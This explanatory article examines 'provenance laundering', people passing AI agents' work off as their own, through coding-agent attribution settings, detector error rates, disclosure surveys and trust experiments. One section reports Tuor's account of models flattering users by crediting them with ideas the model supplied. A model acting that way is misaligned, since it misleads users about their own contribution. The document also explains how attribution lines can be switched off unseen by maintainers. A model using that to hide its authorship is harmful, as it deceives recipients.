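# Provenance laundering: people submitting AI agents' work as their own

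## How an agent's work comes to carry a person's name

Provenance laundering means submitting an AI agent's work under one's own name so that the recipient is misled about where it came from, when the origin matters to them. It can happen with student essays, programmers' bug fixes, peer reviews and survey answers.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps with little human input. A person's whole contribution to a bug fix may be a one-sentence request. The agent typically searches the project's files, edits a few, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, then writes a description of what it changed.

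Provenance means the facts about what made a work, when, and at whose request. Relaying means passing an agent's output on to someone else from one's own account or under one's own name. Relaying is often harmless, as when a colleague forwards an agent's summary and says where it came from. But only some facts about a work stay with it when it is passed on, and the person relaying it has a lot of control over which ones.

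### Two modes of submission

This is easiest to see in software, because programmers keep detailed records of who changed what. A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, with a message and a named author. A pull request is a proposal that a project accept a set of commits. Maintainers review pull requests and decide whether to accept them. Many open-source projects do all this on GitHub, a website that hosts code.

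*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a study of how to recognise coding agents' work, distinguishes two ways that work is submitted. In autonomous submission, the agent submits the pull request from an account marked as its own. In human-mediated submission, a person runs the agent, usually on their own computer, and submits the result from their personal account.

Autonomous submission can preserve a detailed record of an agent's work. When GitHub's own agent, Copilot, runs on GitHub's servers, it appears as the author of every commit it makes, with the person who set the task as co-author. Each commit message also contains a permanent link to the session log, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. By default, anyone with access to the repository (the project's store of code) can open that log and read the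 agent's reasoning for a change. Users can archive these sessions but cannot delete them, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*.

GitHub can generate release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a piece of software. These notes used to credit a Copilot pull request to Copilot alone, but since June 2026 they have credited the developer "with" Copilot. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) says the change gives people recognition for work they do through the agent. No provenance is lost, because the notes still name Copilot. The change suggests that people who direct agents want credit for the result, which seems reasonable.

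### One code change, from the session to the maintainer

When a person submits an agent's work, nearly all of this information can be lost. For example, a developer who wants to fix a memory leak in an open-source project might run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a terminal on a laptop. The developer describes the leak, and the agent reads the source files, finds the cause, edits the code and runs the tests until they pass.

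Claude Code keeps a full transcript of that session on the laptop, in plain text, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic also keeps session data on its own servers, for 30 days under its standard commercial terms and for five years if a consumer has agreed to let the company train on it. The project's maintainer has access to neither copy. If someone asks about the fix two months later, the laptop's copy will probably be gone.

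The developer could share the transcript but has decent reasons not to. It contains whatever the agent's tools read or printed, and Anthropic warns that this can include passwords and other credentials, protected only by the computer's file permissions. A shared transcript would also be weak evidence, because it is an ordinary text file that its owner can edit before sharing. GitHub Copilot sessions on a developer's own machine are also unshared by default, and the developer can delete them.

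Git then records the fix as a commit. It takes the author's name from the developer's configuration, so the commit carries the developer's name whoever wrote the fix. By default, Claude Code adds a line at the end of the commit message naming the model as co-author, for example Claude Sonnet 5, and a sentence in the pull request saying that Claude Code generated it. The person is therefore the author and the model the co-author, the reverse of the Copilot arrangement. The co-author line doesn't show whether the model wrote all of the change or a tenth of it, but together with the commit's date and author it covers the basic facts of provenance.

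According to Anthropic's settings reference, a developer can hide both the attribution line in commits and the attribution text in pull requests by setting Claude Code's "attribution" option to false. A standing instruction to the agent in plain English can do the same. Another option puts a session link in commits, but only for sessions that run in the cloud or that the developer steers remotely, so commits from an ordinary session on a laptop don't include the link.

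A maintainer probably wouldn't notice that a contributor had turned attribution off, because the setting can be stored in files that stay on the contributor's machine. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes several settings files. One is in the developer's home directory and applies to all of their projects. Another is inside the project folder, but when Claude Code creates this file, it configures git to ignore it, so it never reaches anyone else. A maintainer can commit a shared settings file that turns attribution on, which overrides the file in a contributor's home directory but not the private file inside the project. Only settings that an organisation's administrators deploy to the machine override all the others, and an open-source project does not administer its contributors' laptops.

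OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has the same kind of switch, and an empty string in its configuration file turns off the attribution line. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a sample configuration that keeps the line for automated pipelines and drops it for exploratory work. A missing line is therefore poor evidence of an intent to deceive, since some developers will have turned it off for tidiness months earlier and forgotten.

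The maintainer who receives the pull request sees a personal account, a title and description, commits under the developer's name, and the changed code. A developer who spent a weekend fixing the leak without AI would have submitted the same things. The attribution line is missing in both cases, so the maintainer can't use its absence to tell them apart.

A project may require contributors to disclose AI-generated code, or may forbid particular tools, but as Ghaleb (2026) points out in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, it can enforce such a rule only if it can tell which contributions the rule covers. Researchers have the same difficulty. AIDev, a large research collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, identifies Copilot by its dedicated account but can identify Claude Code only by the co-author line. All 458 of the Claude Code pull requests that Ghaleb took from AIDev carry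 that line, as one would expect if the collection cannot find the others. Explicit signs of AI authorship also appear in 5.0% of the "human" pull requests used for comparison.

### An essay from a chat window

An essay loses its provenance with less effort. A student asks a chat assistant for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War, pastes the answer into a word processor and uploads the file to the course website. (Many chat assistants count as agents too, because they now search the web and run code.) The conversation stays in the student's chat account. The clipboard carries the words and formatting but no record of who or what wrote them. The file's properties usually show the student's name, and the course website records the student's login.

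The student had no attribution line to turn off, because ordinary prose doesn't customarily include one. Some word processors keep a version history, and 1,500 words appearing there in a single second would look odd. But exported copies generally don't include that history, so a teacher who receives only a PDF sees just the text and a name. A teacher who asks to see the working document may learn something from its history.

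### What can carry provenance past the relay

Four things can still tell the recipient where the work came from.

- Disclosure is a statement by the submitter that AI was used, and for what.
- An attribution record is information attached to the work that names the tool that made it, such as the co-author line in a commit message.
- A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can check for.
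- Traces in style or ideas are regularities that nobody put there as a signal, such as the commit titled "Initial plan" with which Ghaleb found that Copilot usually opens a pull request.

Disclosure and attribution records reach the recipient only if the submitter lets them through. Whoever runs the model has to build in a watermark as the text is generated. Traces require no one's cooperation, though a submitter can try to edit them out.

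A maintainer can read a disclosure or a co-author line, but someone has to run a test to find a watermark or a stylistic trace, and the test will sometimes be wrong.

### Error rates and base rates

A detector is a program that estimates, from a text alone, whether AI wrote it. Its false positive rate is the share of human work that it flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI work that it fails to flag. Developers can measure both rates on texts whose origin they know.

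A teacher wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine, and neither figure gives that probability. It is the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are AI-made. Precision depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, the share of all submissions that are AI-made.

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 100 of the essays are AI-made, the detector flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 10 are AI-made, it flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 human essays, so only about 48% of its flags are right.

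| Base rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 48% |

Every row uses the same detector. The top row assumes equal numbers of AI and human items because researchers often test detectors that way, as Ghaleb did when separating agents' pull requests from people's. Precision on such a test set can be far higher than a teacher or maintainer will get when few submissions are AI work.

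If b is the base rate, t the share of AI work that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then precision is tb / (tb + f(1 − b)). When b is small, raising precision depends almost entirely on lowering f. In the 1% case, catching every AI essay would raise precision only from 48% to 50%. For 99% of the flags to be right while the detector still catches 90% of AI essays, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one human essay in roughly 11,000.

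The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the base rate, b. If the detector flags a share q of the essays, then b = (q − f) / (t − f), so 99 flags in 1,000 essays give a base rate of 10%. A university can therefore learn roughly how much AI work it receives even if it can't say with confidence which students submitted it. This holds only if the error rates from the test set also hold for the essays being checked, and when AI work is rare, a small difference in those rates can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, 19 flags in 1,000 essays give an estimate of about 1%, but if the detector's false positive rate on these students were 1.9% instead of 1%, the same 19 flags could come from a class in which nobody used AI.

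## What counts as provenance laundering

Passing on an agent's work is provenance laundering when it meets four conditions:

- An AI made a substantial part of the work.
- A person presents the work as their own.
- The recipient has a reason to care where it came from, or a rule requires the submitter to say.
- The recipient ends up with a false belief about where it came from.

A name at the top of an essay or in a commit's author field is usually enough to present the work as that person's own, even without an explicit claim.

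Recipients care about who did the work for different reasons. A teacher wants to find out what a student can do. A maintainer wants to know whether anyone understands the code well enough to fix it next year. A reader of a research article may want to check it differently if a model wrote it, because a model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. *Academ-AI* (2024), a study of apparently undisclosed AI text in academic journals, argues for disclosure for this reason.

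Sometimes a rule makes clear what counts as provenance laundering. A March 2026 policy of CNPq, a Brazilian research funder, requires the scientists it supports to declare any use of generative AI, naming the tool and the purpose. It also forbids them to submit AI-generated content as human-written, according to Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*.

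Disclosure prevents a false belief only if it is accurate. Moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reported that some low-effort AI-generated posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text. Readers of such a post know that AI was involved but are still wrong about how much. An editor who assumes that every submission involves AI, though, has no false belief about an AI-written one, even if its author discloses nothing. Many recipients are probably unsure, which leaves them uninformed but not deceived.

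### Whether intent is required

The four conditions leave out intent, and researchers define deception both with and without it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models, starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the communicator considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a definition that requires only that the sender benefit when the receiver acts on something untrue.

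A developer might submit a fix written by a coding tool that adds no attribution line unless the user asks for one. The developer has never opened the tool's settings or read the project's rule on disclosing AI. The maintainer believes that the developer wrote the fix, and the developer benefits from that belief. This is deception under the benefit-based definition but not under the deliberate-attempt definition.

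If the definition of provenance laundering required intent, it would not cover this developer, and "laundering" would be a fair accusation against anyone it did cover. But hardly anyone could apply the definition, because neither a detector nor a missing co-author line shows what the submitter meant to do. A maintainer would need something like an admission, and nobody could estimate how common the practice is.

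The term doesn't require intent, so it covers careless people as well as dishonest ones. This makes sense from the recipient's side, because the maintainer is wrong about the same thing either way. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most scholarly codes of conduct also count plagiarism as misconduct whether or not the copying was deliberate. The disadvantage is that "laundering" sounds like an accusation. Here it describes what happened to the recipient, and blame is a separate question. In the example, much of the blame seems to belong to whoever chose the tool's default.

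### How much of the work the AI did

Proofreading normally falls outside the definition, because a model that corrects the commas and spelling in a history essay hasn't made a substantial part of it. Publishers draw a similar line. Springer Nature, as Xexéo notes, distinguishes AI-assisted copy editing from generative editorial work. But in an English test for foreign students, the examiner is marking the commas and spelling too. What counts as substantial therefore depends on what the recipient is using the work to judge, and the share of words the AI changed is a poor guide.

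Translation is a clearer example, because the machine supplies every word. If a chemist writes a paper in Portuguese and a model translates it into English, the experiments, data and argument are still the chemist's, and editors assessing the chemistry lose very little. A student who submitted a model's translation as their own in a translation course would clearly be laundering. A chemist with CNPq funding would have to declare the translation, because CNPq's rule covers any type of generative AI at any phase of research.

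People disagree more about cases where a person supplies the ideas and an AI writes the prose. A researcher might give a model detailed notes and get back an article whose every claim was in the notes. A reader who only wants the claims has little to complain about, but the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that most readers want more. Word choice, emphasis and the order of an argument reveal how a writer thinks, and a reader can use them to work out what the writer meant even where the text is literally wrong. If a model chose the words, those clues don't reflect the person's thinking. This seems right for personal essays and much less important for a manual.

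The reverse case is AI ideas in human prose. A student asks a chatbot for a thesis, three arguments and the best objection, then writes the essay without its help. Academic norms already cover taking ideas from another person this way. Brian Martin, discussing plagiarism in science, describes plagiarism of ideas, in which someone writes an original text but uses others' ideas without attribution. If the teacher is grading the student's thinking, the essay meets all four conditions, although the student wrote every sentence. A detector that looks only at wording would miss this case, so researchers have tried to separate AI ideas from AI prose in experiments.

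One objection is that nobody's ideas are entirely their own. Stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) argues that scholars have always assembled their "own" ideas from half-remembered reading, classroom discussion and conference talk, and that the notion of originality mainly serves to police boundaries and distribute academic credit. This is a fair description of scholarship, but it does little to defend the student, because the teacher wanted to know whether the student could assemble the ideas without a chatbot doing it.

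### Ghostwriters, bought essays and plagiarism

A politician who delivers a speechwriter's words also presents someone else's work as their own. Most listeners know that politicians employ speechwriters, so few are misled about who wrote the speech. The case is less clear if the politician uses a chatbot instead, because listeners may assume that a person thought about the speech.

People can also object to AI-generated text when its origin is disclosed. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, and a note in tiny type at the bottom said the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students objected at once and the university apologised (Anderson, 2026, *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate*). This was not provenance laundering, because the university had disclosed where the words came from.

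People have long been uneasy about ghostwriting. Anderson found the term in a 1908 Nebraska newspaper, and reports that mid-20th-century scholars could use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably. Today a ghostwriter agrees to the arrangement, takes a fee and usually gets some credit, if only as a "friend" in the acknowledgements. Ghostwriters also sign a warranty that the work is original, and often take the blame when it isn't. A model can't take any of that responsibility, so it all stays with the person whose name is on the work.

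An essay bought from a human writer isn't provenance laundering by this definition, because no AI made it, but it matches in every other respect. The University of Southern California covers both in one rule, which forbids students to present "content created by others, including generative AI" as their own. The two differ in practice because an essay seller charges money and knows who the customer is. Using a chatbot mostly removes that cost and risk of exposure.

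Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in plagiarizing a human author. The plagiarist receives unearned credit, and the original author loses credit they earned. Provenance laundering always risks the first wrong. The second doesn't apply to the AI, which has no career to damage, but it can apply to people whose work the model learned from.

Their example is a scholar whose AI-drafted paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith, and the model may be unable to trace the paragraph to her paper. Fully disclosing the AI's role would stop the scholar from taking undue credit, but Smith would still get no credit. Readers would also miss the later papers that criticised and repaired her idea. How badly this wrongs Smith depends on whether her paper influenced the output, and a single obscure article may well have had no effect.

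### The AI ghostwriter effect

Some people put their names on AI text that they don't consider their own. Draxler, Werner and colleagues tested this in two experiments using text from GPT-3, an early large language model (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023).

In the first study, in July 2022, each of 30 people produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves. For another they could change up to 30 words of an AI draft, for another they picked one of three AI texts, and for the last they were given an AI text. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-style website with a blank field for the author. They also rated whom each text should belong to, from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI").

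Participants mostly said that the AI-made postcards should belong to the AI, including the ones they had edited. But for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field. Half of the participants had a model trained on samples of their own writing, with no detectable effect on their sense of ownership.

The second experiment, in December 2022, compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Each of 96 participants received two postcards written by GPT-3, one attributed to an AI and the other to a person called Sasha. This time they chose the author from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name.

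| Experiment and source of the text | How participants named the author | Credited the ghostwriter |
|---|---|---|
| First: AI text received as it was | Blank field | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Second: text labelled as AI | Menu | 71 of 96 (74%) |
| Second: text labelled as Sasha's | Menu | 79 of 96 (82%) |

The menu probably explains much of the rise from 23% to 74%, though the experiments differed in other ways, and the second drew people's attention to ghostwriters. If so, many people don't mention AI because a form doesn't prompt them to, which is a reason not to assume bad faith when they leave it out.

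The gap between Sasha and the AI is less well supported. Draxler and colleagues report it as highly significant, with a test statistic of 31.92. But they say they used McNemar's test, which can't give a statistic above 8 when the two totals are 71 and 79 out of the same 96 people. Participants did claim slightly more ownership of a text when they thought an AI had written it, which fits the idea that people see an AI as a tool and a ghostwriter as a colleague.

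Nobody had much reason to care who wrote these postcards, so most of the omissions wouldn't count as provenance laundering. But the omissions suggest that a sense of ownership is a poor guide to what people will declare. It is also a poor guide to who did the writing. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories, though the AI still wrote them.

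### When a model credits the user

A submitter can also be sincerely wrong about whose ideas a work contains. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, uses "attribution laundering" for a model's habit of doing the thinking and then giving the user credit for it. For example, a user types a muddled thought, and the model calls it a great observation and "builds on" it to reach a conclusion the user had not come close to. Tuor blames training on human preferences, in which people compare two replies and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. People will usually choose a reply that flatters the user's contribution over one that tells the user they have confused two issues.

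This is a plausible mechanism, but the essay argues for it without an experiment. Its main evidence is its own text, which Tuor wrote with Claude and had colour-coded by the origin of the ideas. The result was 28% human and 72% AI by character count. That split is uncertain because Claude did the initial labelling and made mistakes. In his published prompts, Tuor complains that Claude credited him with spotting a gap in the literature that Claude had found. Claude also mislabelled the origin of the colour-coding idea, which was his.

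Attribution laundering misleads the user, while provenance laundering misleads whoever receives the work. One can lead to the other. A student who believes that the chatbot only tidied up their argument will honestly declare that they used AI for editing, and the teacher will believe something false. (*LaunderBench* (2026) uses "laundering" in yet another sense, for research agents that repeat a claim without passing on signs that its original source was weak.)

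### People posing as agents

People have also done the reverse, passing off their own words as the work of autonomous agents. Moltbook, a forum supposedly for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion and discuss hiding from humans, and screenshots spread widely. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, shared a post calling for private spaces where humans couldn't watch. A human pretending to be a bot had written that post, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation described by Business Today (2026).

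People could easily pose as agents on Moltbook. A Wired reporter did it with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found a flaw that let him post as any agent on the site, and said nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned the more than 1.6 million registered agents.

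Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous. Most agents there ran on software that wakes them on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena started with a clearly autonomous agent.

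The 15.3% is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule but decides each time whether to post will look irregular even with no human involved. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its expected score is √(1 − p), so it has to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. That expected score never exceeds 1.0, so skipped posts can't explain the 54.8%. Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of every agent that returned, which would raise the agent's score unless the calculation excluded the gap.

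Human influence also comes in degrees. A person may type the post, tell an agent what to post, or only write the file that sets the agent's personality. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that even an agent given only a personality file is closer to a programmable persona than to an independent actor. A person who told an agent what to post on Moltbook was hiding the human's part, whereas handing the same text to a teacher as an essay would hide the agent's. In both cases, the recipient is misled about the contribution they care about.

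### The argument that the practice misleads

The case against provenance laundering is that recipients infer effort, understanding or ability from authorship, and relaying an agent's work under one's own name breaks that link, so it deceives recipients who don't know about it. A common reply is that AI is a tool like a spell-checker, and people can use this reply to dispute each step of the argument.

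A defender can object to the claim about what recipients infer by saying that people stop inferring a skill once a tool supplies it. Nobody concludes from a correctly spelled letter that its writer can spell, and perhaps nobody should now conclude from a good essay that its author can write. But recipients have relied on writing to judge much more than spelling. Xexéo observes that people have long treated writing, reasoning and explanation as signs of understanding and originality, which is why AI writing causes more concern than a calculator does. Some recipients also have no easy substitute for the inference, since a teacher has to grade something. The claim does fail in some cases. For example, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needn't infer anything about the author.

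A defender can also argue that the link holds because using a tool well takes skill. Earp and colleagues note that much of the intellectual labour in AI-assisted writing goes into the prompts. That is true, but it helps only a recipient who knows there were prompts. Everyone else still faces the problem that people can now submit the same work whether or not they understand it.

Suppose a maintainer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new contributor understands a piece of code. If 80% of people who understand the code could write a working fix by hand, and 10% of people who don't understand it could too, then a working fix raises the maintainer's estimate to 89%. If contributors use an agent, those figures might be 95% and 90%, and a working fix raises the estimate only to 51%. Using a spell-checker weakens the evidence about a contributor's spelling, but little else.

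Recipients can directly test whether a submitter understands the work. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reports that the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, require a human who can demonstrate understanding of any new code. Anderson describes a similar test in the late 19th century, when a sculptor went to court to rebut a claim that an assistant had made his sculptures. The judge had the sculptor make a bust on the spot.

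The last version of the objection accepts both premises but denies that silence about a tool is deceptive. A participant in Draxler and colleagues' study said that nobody marks a text to show they used Word or Google Docs. But nobody expects such a note, and no reader would judge the text differently after seeing one. Silence misleads a recipient who expects to be told, such as a teacher who has announced a rule on AI. The submitter's willingness to answer for the work doesn't change what the teacher believes about its origin.

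Those expectations can change. In a course where the teacher assumes that every student uses AI, submitting an AI essay without disclosing it deceives nobody, but a student who wrote theirs without AI would have to show that separately.

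## Why people do not disclose AI use

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57% of employees who use AI at work admit to hiding it. The respondents included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

People answered between November 2024 and January 2025. The question began "At your work, how often have you…", and two of its endings were about concealment:

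| "At your work, how often have you…" | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| "Presented AI-generated content as your own" | 45% | 16% | 39% |

The 57% includes people who answered "rarely". It is close to the average of the two figures. It can't be the share who had done at least one of these things, because 61% had done the first.

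Many of these answers probably don't describe provenance laundering. Someone who never mentions that ChatGPT drafted their routine emails could honestly tick "sometimes". Also, 41% of the employees said their organisation had no policy on generative AI, and another 19% didn't know whether it had one. But people tend to underreport behaviour that looks bad, even in an anonymous survey.

### Disclosure in journals, newspapers and conference papers

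Researchers can also count how often authors mention using AI in their published work. He and Bu did this for journal articles (*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, 2025). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues did it for newspapers (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025), and Mohapatra and Pruthi did it for two AI conferences, ICLR and EMNLP (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, 2026).

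| Type of work | Sample | How researchers identified AI text | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 75,172 full texts published since 2023 | Statistical estimate for groups of papers | 76 papers (0.1% of all papers) |
| Newspaper articles | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, June to September 2025 | Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged 9.1% | 7 of 200 flagged articles (3.5%) |
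| ICLR 2026 submissions | 19,525 papers | No estimate | 64% of all papers |
| EMNLP 2025 accepted papers | 3,216 papers | No estimate | 40% of all papers |

In January 2025, 3,556 of the 5,114 leading journals that He and Bu examined required authors to disclose AI use, and only 27 banned authors from using AI. He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in each group of papers by finding the mix of human and AI writing that best fitted the words. AI text grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

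In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, while the estimated share of AI text was roughly 17%, about 40 times higher. The true gap may be smaller, because He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references. Even if they had missed nine out of ten disclosures, the estimated share of AI text would still be about four times the disclosure rate. A bigger limitation is that their method can't distinguish a paper a model polished from one it wrote.

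The newspaper figure has a different weakness, because few of the writers had a published rule to follow. Of 200 newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked, 186 had no public policy on AI. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector, Pangram, but false alarms probably don't explain the result. An independent test found a false positive rate of 0.08%, and at that rate only about two of the 200 flagged articles would be human work. In a separate comparison, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 78% of Pangram's AI flags. Much of the disagreement may come from articles that mix human and AI writing.

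The conference papers disclosed AI use much more often, probably in part because the conferences asked more directly. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on it, and EMNLP's submission checklist had a place for it. Similarly, Draxler and colleagues found that more people credited the AI when the form offered a menu. But nobody knows how many of the conference papers used AI, so the 64% that disclosed it could be nearly all of those that used it or only about two-thirds.

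The statements also tend to cover the least controversial uses. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. The 109 computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey rated editing among the uses that least needed disclosure and synthetic data as the use that most needed it. Editing is probably more common than generating synthetic data, but it's also the easiest use to admit.

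Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same word-for-word statement that the model had only improved the language and had played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the papers had no authors in common. Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. Some of the 95 teams may have used AI exactly as described, but a reader can't learn much from a statement that so many unrelated teams submitted.

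### The trust penalty

Some people do not disclose AI use because they fear what others will think. A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Other respondents would tell colleagues but not clients. Some wanted to disclose because they would otherwise take more credit than they deserved.

The fear that disclosing AI use lowers trust has some basis. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people judged someone who either did or didn't disclose using AI. Disclosure lowered trust in all of them. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the size of some of these drops: students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less trust in a firm that disclosed AI in its advertising, and clients had 20% less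 trust in a graphic designer who disclosed using AI. The experiments had over 5,000 participants in total.

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell more when someone else revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

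*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, traces the penalty to three impressions: that the person is working in an unusual way, is less committed to the job, and is presenting something that doesn't reflect their own judgement. Recipients infer something close to commitment and personal judgement from authorship, so part of the penalty may be a reasonable response to information. For example, a client could reasonably care that a designer spent ten minutes on a logo.

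In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a clear penalty for messages written both by AI and with its help. But *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews all used American, Dutch or British participants.

The penalty seems to come largely from the disclosure, and much less from the text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested unlabelled posts that AI had refined and found no general loss of trust. A writer who doesn't disclose AI use can therefore often benefit from the AI's help and avoid the penalty.

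### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

The best evidence that people can disclose AI use without seeming less competent comes from software. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. Each piece had a commit message indicating whether the author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank, both assigned at random. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (−0.03 on a standardised scale, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06), while a senior title raised the rating by 0.18.

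Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare them with engineers at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers in an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues rated AI users 9% less competent. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI accounted for essentially all of that penalty, and only 41% of the engineers there had adopted it. This suggests the penalty shrinks as more people in a workplace use AI, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

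Nobody checked whether the Microsoft engineers noticed the disclosure, so some may have missed it. They did mention AI more often in their feedback when the code was labelled as AI-assisted (28 of 238 cases, compared with 7 of 236 otherwise). The label also described a person who had used AI as a tool. Engineers might react differently to learning that an agent had written the whole change and the author hadn't read it.

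Outside software, the results vary. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable people found it. For research abstracts, disclosure can help. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary of *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who saw no disclosure began to speculate about where the text came from, while disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. Readers gave their highest clarity ratings to abstracts described as written by a human and edited by a model, and their lowest quality and trust ratings to those described as written entirely by a model.

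People who expect a penalty for disclosing AI use are often right, but not in every setting. The penalty seems to depend on how familiar the audience is with AI and how much of the work the person admits to having delegated.

### Readers and writers disagree

Some writers don't disclose AI use because they don't think they need to. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 Americans one imaginary case of AI-assisted writing in which no rule prohibited AI. Participants imagined being either the reader or the writer and said whether the writer should disclose the AI use.

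Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of saying disclosure was necessary. If 80% of readers said it was necessary in a given case, about 45% of writers would say the same.

This headline figure applies when the writer gave the AI little direction. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, the reported coefficients imply that the gap almost disappears (−1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046 in log odds). Across all scenarios, writers' odds are about half of readers'.

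Readers were more likely to want disclosure when the AI took the lead, when its words went into the text with little editing, and when the writer couldn't have produced something similar alone. The writer's effort and the purpose of the text made no detectable difference. An essay that an agent produces from a one-sentence request will usually meet the first two conditions and may meet the third. Readers and writers also disagreed most about disclosure when the AI took the lead.

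### The incentive to conceal

In a simple model, a person who discloses AI use loses d, while a person who conceals it has a probability p of being caught and facing a sanction of size S. The average loss from concealment is pS, so concealing leaves the person better off on average when pS < d. If d = 10 and S = 100, this is true whenever p is below 10%.

People are better off concealing AI use if their chance of being caught is below d/S, where d is the loss from disclosing and S is the loss from being caught. If the only sanction is lost trust, S may not be much larger than d. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure is worse than disclosure, but even if it were twice as bad, people would still be better off concealing until the chance of being caught reached 50%. Formal sanctions can make S much larger and so lower d/S. A student may fail a course, and some conferences penalise authors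 who don't disclose.

An institution can make disclosure more attractive by lowering d, raising p or raising S. Raising S is easy to announce, and in the example, doubling it to 200 would lower the threshold to 5%. But the sanction also falls on people whom a detector wrongly flags, and a heavier sanction harms them more. Lowering d avoids this problem. A teacher might promise not to deduct marks for disclosed AI use, though this would make little sense in an exam that tests unaided writing.

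The model leaves out a lot, including that some people disclose because they think it is right, even when they would benefit from staying silent. In Fang and colleagues' data, people who placed more value on transparency were much more likely to call disclosure necessary.

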